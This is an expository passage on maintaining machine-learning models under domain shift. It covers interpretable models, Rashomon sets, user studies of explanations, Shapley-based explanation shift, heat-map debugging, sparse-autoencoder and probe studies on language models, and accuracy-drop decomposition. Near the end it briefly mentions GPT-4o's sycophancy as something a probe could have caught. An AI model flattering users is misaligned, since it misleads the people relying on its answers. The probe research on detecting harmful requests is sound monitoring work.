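Good models can differ in how much they rely on the same input. Using data from FICO, an American credit-scoring company, Rudin and colleagues scrambled one input at a time and measured how much each model's loss increased. Scrambling the share of available credit in use raised the loss of a logistic regression by 23%, but had almost no effect on an additive model with similar accuracy. If that input became unreliable, a lender using the logistic regression could switch to the additive model.

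### What readability costs in accuracy

An owner may hesitate to replace an opaque model with one that is easier to repair but less accurate. The FICO data provide some reassurance about accuracy. The task is to use 23 facts about credit history to predict who will default. FICO released the data for a competition in explaining opaque models, and according to Rudin and colleagues, the organisers did not think accurate interpretable models existed for this problem.

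| Model | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% |
| Seven-leaf decision tree | about 72% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% |
| Additive model with 11 inputs | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% |

The margins were about two percentage points for the five models that the researchers tested on ten different parts of the data, so most of these differences could be due to chance. A computer found the seven-leaf tree in 8.1 seconds.

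Rudin and colleagues argued in their 2021 survey that there is no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, though they accept that very small models usually lose some accuracy. They say that most methods perform about equally well on tabular data with meaningful inputs, and that people who can read a model find problems in the data and arrive at a more accurate model. In her work on New York's power grid, Rudin found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on fixed data, while reading the results and reprocessing the data led to significant improvements.

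Caruana and colleagues start from the opposite view, that developers often have to choose between accuracy and readability. On one of the project's pneumonia datasets, a neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But on the dataset they analysed themselves, the GA²M had the highest AUROC of the models they compared, at 0.858, against 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression. Logistic regression may therefore be a poor test of what readable models can achieve.

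In a larger study of hospital readmissions, their GA²M matched boosted trees with an AUC of 0.783, while logistic regression reached 0.752. The GA²M had more than 4,000 terms, and the researchers examined only the six that contributed most to the predicted risk of each of three patients. An engineer could still inspect any one term, but nobody could keep the whole model in mind as they could a seven-leaf tree. Choosing the GA²M over a simpler model preserved accuracy but gave up some readability.

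These tests all used static data, and the FICO test applicants came from the same dataset as the training applicants. The results suggest that a lender with similar data would lose little accuracy by choosing the readable tree, at least at first. They do not show how any of the models would perform in a recession or how long staff would take to repair them.

### Rashomon sets when the data change

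A list of good models is useful under domain shift only if some of them remain good afterwards. Hsu and colleagues prove that this holds for small covariate shifts. They measure the shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. If D is the old distribution and D′ the new one, and

KL(D ‖ D′) ≤ ε² / 8

then every model within ε/2 of the best on the old data is within ε of the best on the new data.

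The guarantee covers only very small changes. With ε = 0.02, the divergence can be at most 0.00005. If only the share of applicants who own a home changed, it could rise from 50% to about 50.5%. Models may well stay good under larger shifts, but the theorem does not guarantee it, and it does not cover concept shift. Even when the theorem applies, the models are only close to the best available, and all of them may be less accurate than before if the task has become harder.

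They also changed some of the records in four datasets and recalculated the sets. With 6% of records changed, more than 80% of the models remained in the sets. But they also increased the tolerance, ε, by twice the share of changed records. Here that adds 0.12, which is much looser than the usual 0.01 to 0.03.

They also show that the error rates of two models on any set of cases can't differ by more than the share of those cases on which their predictions differ. Suppose a broken input causes a tree to misclassify 40% of applicants, and a possible replacement gives a different answer for only 5% of all applicants. The replacement will still misclassify at least 35%. A lender therefore needs alternatives that disagree with the failed model on the affected cases, not just ones that were equally accurate in the past.

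Their experiments support this for deliberate attacks, in which someone alters the inputs to fool a particular tree. The more a tree differed from the attacked one, the more accuracy it kept. The benefit could be smaller for a natural shift, which doesn't target a particular tree. They also found that releasing many models makes it easier to reconstruct the training data, which matters to a bank or hospital that wants to publish its alternative models.

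Models that seem interchangeable on old data may also respond differently to new data. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) examined policies, which are models that choose a series of actions. The policies behaved identically in their original setting but relied on different inputs, and their behaviour diverged when the distribution shifted. Switching models could therefore improve or worsen results, and the owner could not tell which from past accuracy. If the fault is a broken field, staff can read the models to see which ones avoid it. If the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, they will probably need new outcome data to choose a model.

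### Whether people notice the errors of a model they can read

The embryo example assumes that a user who can see a model's reasoning will notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this assumption in four experiments, asking 3,800 members of the public to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help.

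The model was a linear regression. Some participants saw its formula, and others saw only its inputs and prediction. In most of the experiments, the researchers also varied whether the model used two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same facts about them, and the two-input and eight-input models gave the same predictions for all but one apartment. Any difference in participants' behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

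To create a large error, the researchers used a fault in the formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. They invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. They then measured how far participants moved away from the model's price.

| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the error |
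|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices ten times lower | Worse (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants made their own estimate before seeing the model | No clear difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | Two-input model only | Worse (p < 0.001) |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message said the apartment was unusual | No clear difference (p = 0.996) |

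The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if seeing the formula had no effect. The last experiment also included a smaller three-bathroom apartment, with similar results. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the opaque eight-input version.

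Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd layout of the apartment. The warning removed the disadvantage, which fits this explanation. Making an estimate beforehand made people look at the apartment first, which may have helped for a similar reason. A hospital could use either remedy with an opaque model too.

These results seriously weaken the idea that users will catch faults in real time. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, and the harmful effect appeared in three of the four large experiments. It is less clear that the findings apply to professionals. The participants were online workers with little practice on the task, and an embryologist would probably find a mismatched embryo more striking than a layperson finds an extra bathroom. But a doctor with many patients may have even less time to study a formula.

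The experiments also provide evidence in favor of interpretable models. The researchers knew which apartments would fool the model because they had read its formula, and they say that detailed debugging would have been harder with an opaque model. Looking for weaknesses in a formula is a different task from judging individual predictions, so Rudin's claim about troubleshooting may be right for engineers even if displaying the model doesn't help users.

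Later experiments tested different things, but they also show no clear benefit for users. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) compared readable and opaque versions of predictions with 280 participants. The researchers expected transparency to affect how well people did the task, but found no significant effect on their average error (p = 0.09), with transparency accounting for about 1% of the variation. Because the experiment measured overall performance, it doesn't show whether transparency makes people better or worse at catching a rare, large mistake.

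### Images and text

Because a single pixel or word often means little, developers have built neural networks that first turn the raw data into something people can recognise. Rudin and colleagues say that several such networks for images are as accurate as opaque ones. These networks would count as only partly interpretable, because people can follow the last steps of the calculation but not the earlier ones.

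A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of training images, called prototypes. It then adds up the similarities:

score for a diagnosis = Σₖ wₖ × similarity(image, prototype k)

The weight wₖ sets how much a match with prototype k counts towards the diagnosis. A doctor can look at each matched pair and judge whether the two parts are alike. If a prototype in an X-ray network matched the metal markers that reveal the hospital, an engineer could set its weight to zero, but another prototype might still identify the hospital from a different part of the image.

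Users may also be able to correct a prototype network in real time by switching to another good one, instead of retraining it after each objection. For this purpose, *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) introduced what its researchers call the first method for approximating a Rashomon set (the set of good models for a task) in computer vision. Earlier methods handled only yes-or-no predictions from tabular data.

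A concept bottleneck network first estimates concepts that people have named, such as "cloudy area in the lung" and "fluid around the lung", and a simple model then predicts the diagnosis from those estimates alone. If the network detects fluid where a radiologist sees none, the radiologist can change that value and get a new prediction. An engineer can edit the simple model as they would a point score. But the part that estimates the concepts from the image is still opaque, so, as with the drowsiness detectors, the engineer may see which estimate is wrong without knowing why.

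The reasons these networks display may also be misleading. A prototype network measures similarity with its own internal numbers, so two image parts that look alike to a person may match for another reason, such as the brightness of the scan. An engineer can test this by making a change that people would barely notice, such as compressing the image file, and checking whether the matches change.

To test a concept bottleneck model, the engineer can cover the part of the image that contains the fluid. If the estimate of fluid remains high, the network is inferring it from something else, perhaps other signs that usually accompany it. The network could be accurate for years and then fail when those signs stop occurring together.

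Concepts also need to make sense to the people who use them. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) asked participants to work out which features of computer-generated animals influenced an image model. The researchers knew the right answers because they had built biases into the images. Participants who were given concept-based explanations were right 32.2% of the time. A second group, who used a simple baseline that let them compare images and the model's predictions, were right 80.8% of the time. A third group, who saw images that a network had altered to change the prediction, scored 84.5%.

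This test evaluated concept explanations for an existing network, not a concept bottleneck, in which people choose and name the concepts beforehand. Named concepts may be easier to understand. Still, the baseline, which required no access to the model's workings, did far better than an explanation meant to reveal them.

With text, an account of the model's steps can become too long to check. *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024) studied a model that turns ordinary questions into database queries. Participants who saw the most detail said the explanations were long and complicated, though some found them educational. The detail helped with hard questions but not the hardest ones. Participants who saw the least detail were more cautious about accepting the model's answers.

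## Explaining an opaque model after it fails

Many owners keep an opaque model because it is already in use or because developers can make only part of it readable, as with models for images and text. When the model fails, owners can use post hoc explanations to look for the fault. Some methods also compare explanations from before and after a change in the data, which can reveal a problem before any outcomes are known.

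### Shapley values

Feature attribution divides a prediction among the model's inputs. A popular method uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its contributors. In machine learning, each input is assigned a share of the difference between the model's prediction for one case and its average prediction.

Let val(T) be how far the expected prediction moves from the average once the values of the inputs in a set T are known. In a model with p inputs, the Shapley value of input j is

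Sⱼ = Σ [ |T|! (p − |T| − 1)! / p! ] × [ val(T ∪ {j}) − val(T) ]

The sum covers every set T that leaves out input j. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in T come before j. The second bracket is the change in the expected prediction when j joins T. Sⱼ is therefore the average of this change over all orderings.

Suppose a sepsis model predicts a 50% risk for patients with both high lactate and low blood pressure, and 10% for everyone else. Half of all patients have high lactate, half have low blood pressure, and the two are independent, so the average prediction is 20%. For a patient with both, learning the lactate value first raises the expected prediction from 20% to 30%. Learning it after the blood pressure raises the prediction from 30% to 50%. Lactate gets the average of these two changes, 15 points, and blood pressure gets the other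 15.

In a linear model with independent inputs, the order makes no difference, and the formula becomes

Sⱼ = wⱼ × (xⱼ − μⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the input's weight, xⱼ its value and μⱼ its average. Suppose a lender calculates the risk of default, in percent, as 2 + 0.2 × (percentage of the credit limit in use) + 3 × (missed payments). The average applicant uses 40% of the limit and has missed 0.5 payments, so the average prediction is 11.5%. An applicant who uses 90% and has missed no payments has a predicted risk of 20%. Credit use contributes 0.2 × (90 − 40) = 10 percentage points and missed payments contribute 3 × (0 − 0.5) = −1.5, which add up to the 8.5-point difference between this applicant's prediction and the average.

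Someone who can read this formula learns little from the attributions. The attributions are more useful for an opaque model, but harder to calculate. The number of sets T doubles with each extra input, so 20 inputs give more than a million sets in all. Software such as SHAP therefore often approximates the values.

### Explanation shift

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, turn attributions into a monitoring method:

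1. Calculate the attributions for cases from the training period that the model did not train on.
2. Calculate them for new cases.
3. Train a second model, the detector, to tell the old attributions from the new ones.
4. Measure the detector's AUROC. A value near 0.5 means it cannot tell them apart, and a higher value means the data now affect the model's predictions differently.
5. Check which inputs the detector relied on.

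None of these steps requires outcomes, so label delay does not slow the method down.

For example, in the three-item sepsis score from earlier, high lactate is worth 3 points, and 10% of patients used to have it. Its attribution is therefore 3 × (1 − 0.10) = 2.7 for those patients and 3 × (0 − 0.10) = −0.3 for the rest. After the laboratory changes its units, every patient appears to have high lactate and gets an attribution of 2.7.

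In a random pair of one old and one new patient, the new patient has the higher lactate attribution 90% of the time, and the two are equal 10% of the time. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95. The attributions for fever and age have not changed, so an engineer could tell from the detector's weights that the change is in lactate, even without being able to interpret the score.

A simple check on the inputs would have caught this fault too, so explanation shift is worth the extra work only if it catches changes that simpler checks miss or avoids some of their false alarms.

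Mougan and colleagues compared it with simpler tests in two experiments. In one, two inputs became increasingly correlated while each kept its own distribution, and the outcome depended partly on their product. In the other, they trained models on income data from White Americans and then raised the share of Black Americans among the new cases. The models did not receive race as an input.

The table shows how closely each test's signal followed the size of the shift, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the values in one distribution would have to move to match the other.

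| Test | Inputs become correlated | New group, logistic regression | New group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation shift | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Inputs, KS test | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Inputs, detector | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Predictions, Wasserstein distance | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, KS test | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Predictions, detector | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |

In the first experiment, the KS test on the inputs missed the shift because neither input's own distribution had changed, but the attributions did change. When a model multiplies two independent inputs that each average zero, each input's attribution is half of the product. If the inputs become positively correlated, the product is positive more often, and both attributions rise.

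But the predictions rise too, so the Wasserstein distance between old and new predictions did nearly as well. In the second experiment, the KS test on the inputs did as well as explanation shift. An owner who only wants an alarm could therefore get most of the benefit with much less work by comparing predictions.

The first experiment may also underestimate how well a test on the inputs can detect a change. Mougan and colleagues used logistic regression to tell old attributions from new ones. If they also used it on the raw inputs, it had little chance of success, because it adds up the inputs separately and cannot represent a change in how two of them vary together. A more flexible detector might have found the change. The correlations in the table do not show how often each test would raise a false alarm in a real hospital or bank.

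Explanation shift has a clearer advantage when changes in the inputs cancel out. Suppose the lender's applicants start to use 46% of their credit limits on average instead of 40%, while their average number of missed payments falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The average prediction stays at 11.5%, because the first change adds 1.2 points and the second subtracts 1.2. But the average attribution for credit use rises from 0 to 1.2, and the average attribution for missed payments falls from 0 to −1.2. Mougan and colleagues confirmed this in a test where the attributions clearly changed while the distribution of predictions stayed the same.

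Engineers can also use the method to identify which inputs to examine. The researchers trained a model on Californian data from 2014 to predict who earns more than $50,000, then applied it to several states and Puerto Rico in 2018. Attributions had changed least in California and most in Puerto Rico, where place of birth contributed most to the difference. These results don't show whether the predictions in Puerto Rico had become less accurate.

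### Unused inputs and concept shift

An ordinary drift alarm can go off when an input changes, even if that input has no effect on the model. In the linear formula, such an input has a weight of zero, so its attribution is zero whatever its value. Mougan and colleagues tested this with three independent inputs, one of them unrelated to the outcome. Raising that input by 1 in the new data changed the inputs but not the attributions or predictions.

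This could help the organisation in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews that wanted to know which drifting inputs mattered to its model. It also means the same change in the data can trigger an alarm for one model and not another. When Mougan and colleagues tested decision trees, a new group of people affected the attributions of deeper trees but had no visible effect on those of trees with only one or two levels of questions.

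The same property prevents the method from detecting pure concept shift, because an attribution depends only on the model and the inputs. If a recession doubles everyone's odds of default, the lender's model stays the same, and the applicants may look the same too. The applicant who uses 90% of the credit limit still gets attributions of 10 and −1.5 and a predicted risk of 20%, although the true risk is now 33%. Since the attributions don't change, the detector's AUROC stays near 0.5.

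A readable model has the same blind spot, as the fever example showed. Explanation shift could detect missing data like that in Kopanitsa's study if the model uses the affected inputs, but a simple count of missing inputs could also detect it.

Once outcomes are known, the owner can fit a second model to the new data and compare its attributions with those of the old one. Mougan and colleagues tried this on artificial data in which the outcome first depended on X₁² × X₂ and then on X₁ × X₂². The two models' attributions differed, even though the distributions of inputs and outcomes had not changed.

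This comparison needs many outcomes to be reliable. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) calculated SHAP values for several types of model that performed well on five public datasets. The explanations varied a lot with fewer than 128 training cases, but agreed more as the data grew. A lender that compares attributions after its first 50 defaults and repayments might therefore mistake chance differences for a change in the economy.

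### Whether explanations help people find faults

With explanation shift, a computer does the comparison, but engineers often inspect explanations by eye. For an image model, an attribution method usually produces a heat map highlighting the pixels that most affect the prediction.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately created four kinds of fault and checked whether these heat maps revealed them. They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells models that recognise dog breeds. The participants saw photographs, predictions and heat maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend each model from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

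| Fault | Heat maps | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut in the image background | Highlighted the background | Unsure, with median ratings of 2 to 3 |
| Wrong labels in the training data | Looked much the same as with correct labels | Rejected the model, mainly because of its predictions |
| Accidental reset of the model's weights | Barely changed for some methods, even when upper layers were reset | Rejected the model because of its predictions |
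| Images unlike the training data | Sometimes looked like those of a model trained on such images | Rejected the model because of its predictions |

To create the shortcut, the researchers had placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The model could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures with no animal. The heat maps correctly highlighted the background, and most participants noticed that the model was not focusing where they expected, but some still recommended it.

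The last fault in the table is the closest to domain shift. Participants saw dogs of breeds that the model had never learned to recognise, and they rejected the model because it got the breeds wrong. Adebayo and colleagues point out that this result may depend on the task, since most people know something about dogs. A layperson looking at X-rays could not tell that a diagnosis was wrong, and might rely more on the heat map. But a radiologist could probably judge the diagnosis directly, as the participants did with the dogs.

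*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) later tested what happens when nobody tells the engineer which shortcut to look for. In its example, an engineer receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. The engineer does not know that the model actually relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

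The researchers built models with this kind of fault by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of training images. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to new images from other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class that had the signal in training. They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for all three signals.

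They tested heat maps, concept activation and training point ranking. Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as stripes. Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

Heat maps and concept activation could reveal a tag or stripes if the researchers knew to test for them, but worked less well for blur. When the signal was unknown, none of the methods reliably separated faulty models from normal ones, partly because a faulty model's heat map can look normal on an X-ray without a tag. Heat maps also raised false alarms by making normal models appear to rely on the signals.

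A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, gave similar results. None of the explanations helped people who had not been warned about possible shortcuts. Among those who had been warned, only concept activation helped, and only when the signals were visible.

These results are discouraging for anyone hoping to check a model before deployment. After a failure, an engineer has the advantage that the failed cases may contain the cause. If a hospital starts putting a new tag on its X-rays and the model fails on those images, a heat map of a failed image might highlight the tag. The studies did not test whether heat maps help in this situation. Both also used image models. For a model that uses lab values, an attribution can name "lactate", which is easier to act on than a bright patch on a heat map.

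### When the explanation misstates the model

Rudin argues that a separate explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, so an engineer who finds a clear explanation still has to check whether it is true of the model. Domain shift makes this worse, because an explanation that matched the model on the old data may not match it on the new data.

*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives a simple example with two inputs that at first always agree. The model uses only one of them and the explanation uses only the other, so the explanation predicts the model's output perfectly until the inputs differ.

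Suppose a lender receives records of missed payments from two credit bureaus, A and B, and the records always match. An opaque model refuses the 20% of applicants who have a missed payment in A's records. An explanation fitted to the model's decisions might use B's records instead and still predict every decision correctly. Then A's feed fails and reports zero for everyone. The model now accepts all applicants, but the explanation predicts that it will still refuse 20% of them. An engineer who trusted the explanation would check B's feed and find nothing wrong.

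Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a way to reduce this risk. Instead of choosing the explanation E that best matches the model B on the old data, they choose the one with the smallest average worst-case error when the inputs change slightly:

minimise over E: average of max over δ of Loss(E(x + δ), B(x + δ))

Each δ is a small change to a few of the inputs. In the lender's case, changing A's record alone would alter the model's decision but not the explanation's, so the method would favour an explanation that used A. On health, criminal justice and education data, the method's explanations held up better under shifts than those of three established methods, and were at least as accurate on the original data. But the user has to set a limit on the size of the changes in advance, and a feed that suddenly reports zeros might exceed that limit.

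Shapley values can also credit an input that the model does not use. If 1 stands for a refusal and the average output is 0.2, the Shapley values for an applicant with a missed payment must add up to 0.8. Under the definition given earlier, each bureau gets 0.4 even though the model uses only A's record, because knowing B's record reveals A's. Some software varies each input independently and gives the whole 0.8 to A, but it has to test combinations that never occur, such as a missed payment at only one bureau. An unused input is therefore certain not to affect explanation shift only if it is independent of the other inputs or the software treats it as independent.

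A defender of explanations can reply that even an imperfect explanation helps if it gives the engineer a good idea of where to look. Suppose a model has 130 inputs, one of them is broken, and each takes an hour to check. If the engineer checks them in random order, finding the fault takes 65.5 hours on average. Suppose an explanation lists ten suspects and includes the broken input 70% of the time. If the engineer checks those ten first and then, if necessary, the rest, the average falls to 0.7 × 5.5 + 0.3 × 70.5 = 25 hours.

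With these figures, the list saves time if it includes the broken input more than 7.7% of the time, the rate for ten randomly chosen inputs. This assumes the engineer can recognise the fault when checking the broken input. If the engineer edits or removes an input based only on an explanation, and the explanation is wrong, the change can create a second fault.

The reply is therefore strongest for broken inputs, where checking the data feed is enough to find the fault. It is weaker for shortcuts in images, which may have no single location, as Zech and colleagues found with chest X-rays. It also doesn't show that explanations are as good as a readable model, since someone who could read the lender's rule would see at once that it used bureau A.

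### Reading a language model's activations

Owners of large language models can't choose a readable model instead, because nobody knows how to build one with the same abilities. They can, however, examine what happens inside the model. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list at each layer. Researchers can record these numbers and look for patterns.

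A probe is a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, that estimates from the activations whether a text has some property:

log-odds of the property = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

The h's are the d activations at one layer, and the w's are weights that researchers fit to examples with and without the property. A probe might estimate whether a text is about medicine or whether a user wants help with something harmful. Running a probe takes little compute, but people can't learn much by reading its weights, because a single activation rarely means anything on its own.

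A sparse autoencoder tries to solve this problem. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few parts from a very large collection:

h ≈ c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Each dᵢ is a fixed pattern of activations, c is a constant and zᵢ is the strength of pattern i in the current text. Training penalises the network for using many patterns at once, so nearly all the z's are zero for any one token. Researchers call each pattern, together with its strength, a feature. They look at the texts in which a feature is strongest and give it a label such as "mentions of living rooms". Another language model often does the labelling.

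A probe that uses a few labelled features resembles the point scores described earlier. Researchers hoped it would also perform better under domain shift, because a probe limited to a short list of real concepts should be less able to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this idea on Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. The researchers collected 113 classification tasks and created or found shifted versions of eight. Three were in a different language, three altered the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two were harder tests of grammar and logic. The researchers trained the probes on the original data and tested them on 300 shifted examples per task.

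Overall, ordinary probes did better on the shifted data than probes built from features. Feature probes also had no consistent advantage in the other conditions tested, such as very little training data or many wrong labels.

One task was to recognise whether an English sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single feature did this almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64. They then translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French.

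The example can support either side of the argument about explanations. The researchers traced the failure to one feature and confirmed the cause with a simple test, which would have been harder with an ordinary probe. But the feature's label was misleading because it mentioned living rooms without specifying that the text had to be in English. A user who trusted the label would have expected the probe to work on French text. Another feature identified Italian topics very well (AUROC 0.989), although its automatic label described it as names of researchers and scientific authors.

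Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to repair the feature probes. They had a language model rank the eight features in a probe by how relevant their labels were to the task, then removed the least relevant. This raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for the living-room task and 0.052 for a test of logic, far less than the shift had lowered it. The probes failed mainly because relevant features stopped working on the new data, and removing irrelevant ones could not fix that.

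Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reached a similar result in a 2025 post about a more practical task. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests, including disguised ones, and tested them on datasets with disguises not in the training data. An ordinary probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the shifted data.

Probes built from single features could not fit the training data well. Probes built from about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe after the shift. Retraining the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half of the gap. The researchers had expected a few features to generalise better than the full set of activations.

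Part of the explanation may be that the autoencoder discards useful information. To test this, Smith and colleagues trained ordinary probes on the autoencoder's approximation of the activations instead of the activations themselves. On test data similar to the training data, performance fell by only 0.0018. On the shifted data, it fell by 0.048, about 27 times as much. The approximation looked nearly perfect until the data changed, as the lender's explanation did until bureau A's feed failed. Rudin's objection applies here too, because the autoencoder is a second model that can itself fail under domain shift.

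The two studies' results are more encouraging for finding faults in data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Some of the harmless examples were questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. Users might well phrase a harmful request as a question, and a probe that relied on this pattern could miss it. The researchers found several such patterns and corrected them before the main test. The corrections also helped the ordinary probe, so the autoencoder contributed to its high score.

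Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar problem in a dataset of human and AI writing. A feature that responded mainly to punctuation could separate the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. But they could reach the same conclusion with an ordinary probe, by running it on 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing that it responded most strongly to punctuation.

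After these results, Smith and colleagues gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They still consider the method promising for investigating mysterious failures, and argue that a decent approximation of what a model computes may be good enough for debugging. This is the same reply as the one about the engineer with ten suspects, and it has the same limits. For example, no account of the activations would have located Anthropic's token-selection bug, because the bug was outside the model.

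Ordinary probes seem the better choice for routine monitoring, since they take little compute and performed well in both studies. But someone has to decide beforehand what a probe should detect and collect examples of it, as OpenAI would have had to do to catch GPT-4o's sycophancy with one. A sparse autoencoder produces its features without a list of expected problems, so it may still help engineers notice a problem that nobody had thought to test for.

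## Diagnosis and retraining without looking inside the model

Readable models, explanations and probes all show engineers something about how a model reaches its predictions. Some argue that owners can maintain a model without knowing this. The owners would measure how well it performs, use statistics to work out what changed in the data, and then recalibrate or retrain it.

### The case for testing models instead of explaining them

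In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors already rely on treatments they cannot fully explain. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and it is still unclear how lithium stabilises mood. They used both because they had evidence that the drugs worked. London concluded that evidence of a model's accuracy can matter more than an explanation of how it works, and that putting interpretability ahead of accuracy could harm patients.

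In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued that existing explanation methods cannot show whether a particular prediction is right. They recommended thorough testing instead, including on data from outside the hospital that built the model. They mainly criticise post hoc explanations, which Rudin also distrusts, but she would replace the opaque model rather than test it more thoroughly.

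The comparison with drugs is weaker under domain shift. A drug's chemistry stays the same after its trial and patients' bodies change slowly, but a laboratory can change the units it reports to a model overnight. Antibiotics are a closer match because bacteria become resistant to them. Hospitals repeatedly test which antibiotics still work, so this analogy supports constant monitoring as well as a good trial before launch.

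Later versions of the view include such monitoring. In *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024) recommend that hospitals combine four approaches. Developers choose inputs whose relation to the outcome is likely to stay stable. A team watches for planned changes, such as software updates. A program tracks the model's performance and starts an update when performance falls. Users report predictions that look wrong, though the researchers would keep this as a last resort because it reduces trust. None of this requires anyone to understand the model's calculation, but the team must know which inputs each model uses.

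Yousef and colleagues take a similar position on pathology. They accept heat maps as an aid to reviewing errors, but not as proof that a model is valid. They want laboratories to decide in advance when to investigate a model, suspend it or return to an earlier version.

### Splitting a drop in accuracy between causes

Suppose a hospital's model is wrong for 10% of young patients and 20% of old ones. If 80% of patients are young, its overall error is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12%. Two years later, half the patients are old, and the error among them has risen to 40%. The overall error is now 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 25%. The hospital wants to know how much of the 13-point rise comes from the change in the mix of patients and how much from a changed relation between inputs and outcome among the old.

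One way is to change the mix first and keep the error rates fixed. The overall error is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15%, so the mix accounts for 3 points and the relation for the other 10. But the hospital could equally change the relation first. The overall error is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16%, so the relation accounts for 4 points and the mix for 9.

The order matters because each change makes the other worse. Alone, the change in mix would add 3 points and the change in the relation 4, for a total of 7. The remaining 6 points arise because old patients' share of the total has risen by 30 percentage points and their error rate has risen by 20 (0.30 × 20 = 6). All 6 points are assigned to whichever change is counted second. A hospital might therefore pay for a new model if it saw only the first split, or blame its changing population if it saw only the second.

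Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing the two relations on a population in between. If p(x) is the frequency of a kind of patient in the old data and q(x) its frequency in the new data, the shared population is

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.3 = 0.308 for the young and 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.143 for the old. Scaling these values to add up to 1 gives a shared population that is 68% young and 32% old. The hospital then moves from the original situation to the new one in three steps.

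| Population | Error rates | Overall error | Change | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old mix | Old | 12.0% | | |
| Shared mix | Old | 13.2% | +1.2 | Mix |
| Shared mix | New | 19.5% | +6.3 | Relation |
| New mix | New | 25.0% | +5.5 | Mix |

The mix gets 6.7 points in total and the relation 6.3. This split is a compromise between the two orders and is still partly a matter of convention. The first step for the mix uses the old error rates and the last uses the new ones, which Cai and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary. Another formula they consider, in which s(x) is proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x), would give the relation 5.7 points. Averaging the two orders, as a Shapley value does, would give the relation 7 points.

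The stronger reason for using a shared population is that the relation can only be compared for kinds of patients that appear in both datasets. If the earlier data had included no elderly patients, nobody could know what the model's error on them used to be.

If the model has one input, the hospital can count the shares by hand, but with 200 inputs it trains a second classifier to tell old records from new ones. It then gives the most weight to the records that the classifier cannot clearly classify as old or new. The hospital needs the inputs, the outcomes and the model's errors, but no access to the model's calculation.

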